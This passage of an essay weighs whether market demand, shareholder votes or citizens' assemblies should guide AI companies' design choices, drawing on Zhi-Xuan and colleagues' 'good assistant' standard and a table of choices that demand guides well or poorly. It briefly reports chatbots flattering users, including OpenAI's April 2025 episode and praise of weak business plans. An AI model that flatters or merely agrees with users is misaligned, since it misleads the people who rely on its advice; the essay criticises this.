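Shareholder welfare has a worse form of the income problem as a guide to humanity's benefit, because votes go with shares and most people in the world own none. The people who suffer the damage are represented only through shareholders' concern for others. Hart and Zingales also acknowledge that managers could use ethical aims as cover for serving themselves. A vote would change little at Anthropic or OpenAI, because four of Anthropic's founders can decide any general shareholder vote and OpenAI's Foundation appoints its board. In practice, the founders or the Foundation's directors set the weight λ themselves, which is the arrangement Friedman objected to.

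Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as the goal, because people's preferences come from their values and circumstances and can adapt to an addictive product or an oppressive society. They say an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role, as people expect of a doctor or a driving instructor. For a general chatbot, they propose the standard of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the person wants, leaves hard choices to them, and refuses to harm others on their behalf. A good assistant would tell the user with a weak business plan what is wrong with it, even if the company loses a subscriber as a result.

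They note that AI training already works partly in this way. Paid raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, and seldom whether they would enjoy it, while thumbs-up clicks record what users liked. On this view, OpenAI's mistake in April 2025 was to mix users' approval into a system that was supposed to measure quality.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Hayek too, but against the idea of one powerful AI that works out everyone's preferences and maximizes the total, since such a system would face the central planner's problem on a larger scale. They also think no developer would build one, because even developers with social missions need to raise capital. They prefer many AI systems with different purposes, each under limits that protect outsiders. This would leave markets a large role, since demand could decide which assistants people use, but demand would not set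 the limits.

The difficulty is who writes the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them, and suggest relying on what people would hypothetically agree to when no real agreement exists. At present, AI companies work out that hypothetical agreement themselves, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A standard written this way may still be better than a click count, because outsiders can read it and complain when the company ignores it.

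Public deliberation is another way to judge what benefits humanity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to experiments that trained models on principles gathered from groups of people, and to proposals for democratic bodies with authority over AI. Each member of a well-chosen assembly has one vote, whatever their income. Organizers can invite people who have never used a chatbot, or whose jobs it threatens. They can also ask members to consider future generations, though no one can speak for those generations with any authority. An assembly also has time to hear expert evidence on questions that users decide quickly.

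Deliberation by an assembly is slow, and a company that updates its model every few weeks cannot consult one about each version. An assembly in one country also has no claim to speak for other countries. Large majorities can be wrong about small groups, which is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that on some questions the views of the people most at risk should count for more, or that those people should have a veto. For example, copyright holders might veto a chatbot that reproduces their stories, even if most users would enjoy it. Deliberation is best suited to a few general rules that last for years, such as one on whether a companion chatbot may tell a teenager it loves them.

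### Which design choices demand guides well

How far a company can rely on demand depends on who feels the effects of a choice and how soon they notice them.

| Design choice | Who feels the effects | Can customers judge it? | How well demand guides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, reliability, layout | The user | Yes, at once | Well |
| Code that works | The buyer, and others if it has security holes | Mostly | Well, except for security |
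| Quality in a language with few rich speakers | Its speakers | Yes | Right direction, far too little weight |
| Medical, legal or financial answers | The user and their family | Rarely, or too late | Poorly |
| Praise and agreement | The user and people they quarrel with | Often not | Poorly, and often in the wrong direction |
| Romantic or clinging companions | The user, sometimes a child | Not reliably | Poorly |
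| Help with dangerous requests | Strangers | The buyer wants the harm | In the wrong direction |
| When to release a risky model | Everyone, including future people | No | Hardly at all |

Most of a company's daily decisions are like those in the top two rows. An engineer can decide whether a table should have borders without a theory of human flourishing, and an AI company that ignored its customers on such matters would serve humanity worse and earn less. The argument for markets holds for more decisions than critics of commercial AI usually admit, but the decisions where it fails are among the most important.

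Companies can also make demand a better guide by asking users for their views later. Someone whose weak business plan is praised by a chatbot is pleased with it that day. Their answer a year later, after the business had opened or failed, would be better evidence of whether the advice had helped. Delayed questions cost more, reach fewer people and come too late for the next release. They would also miss the people whose lives went worst, who may no longer be customers.
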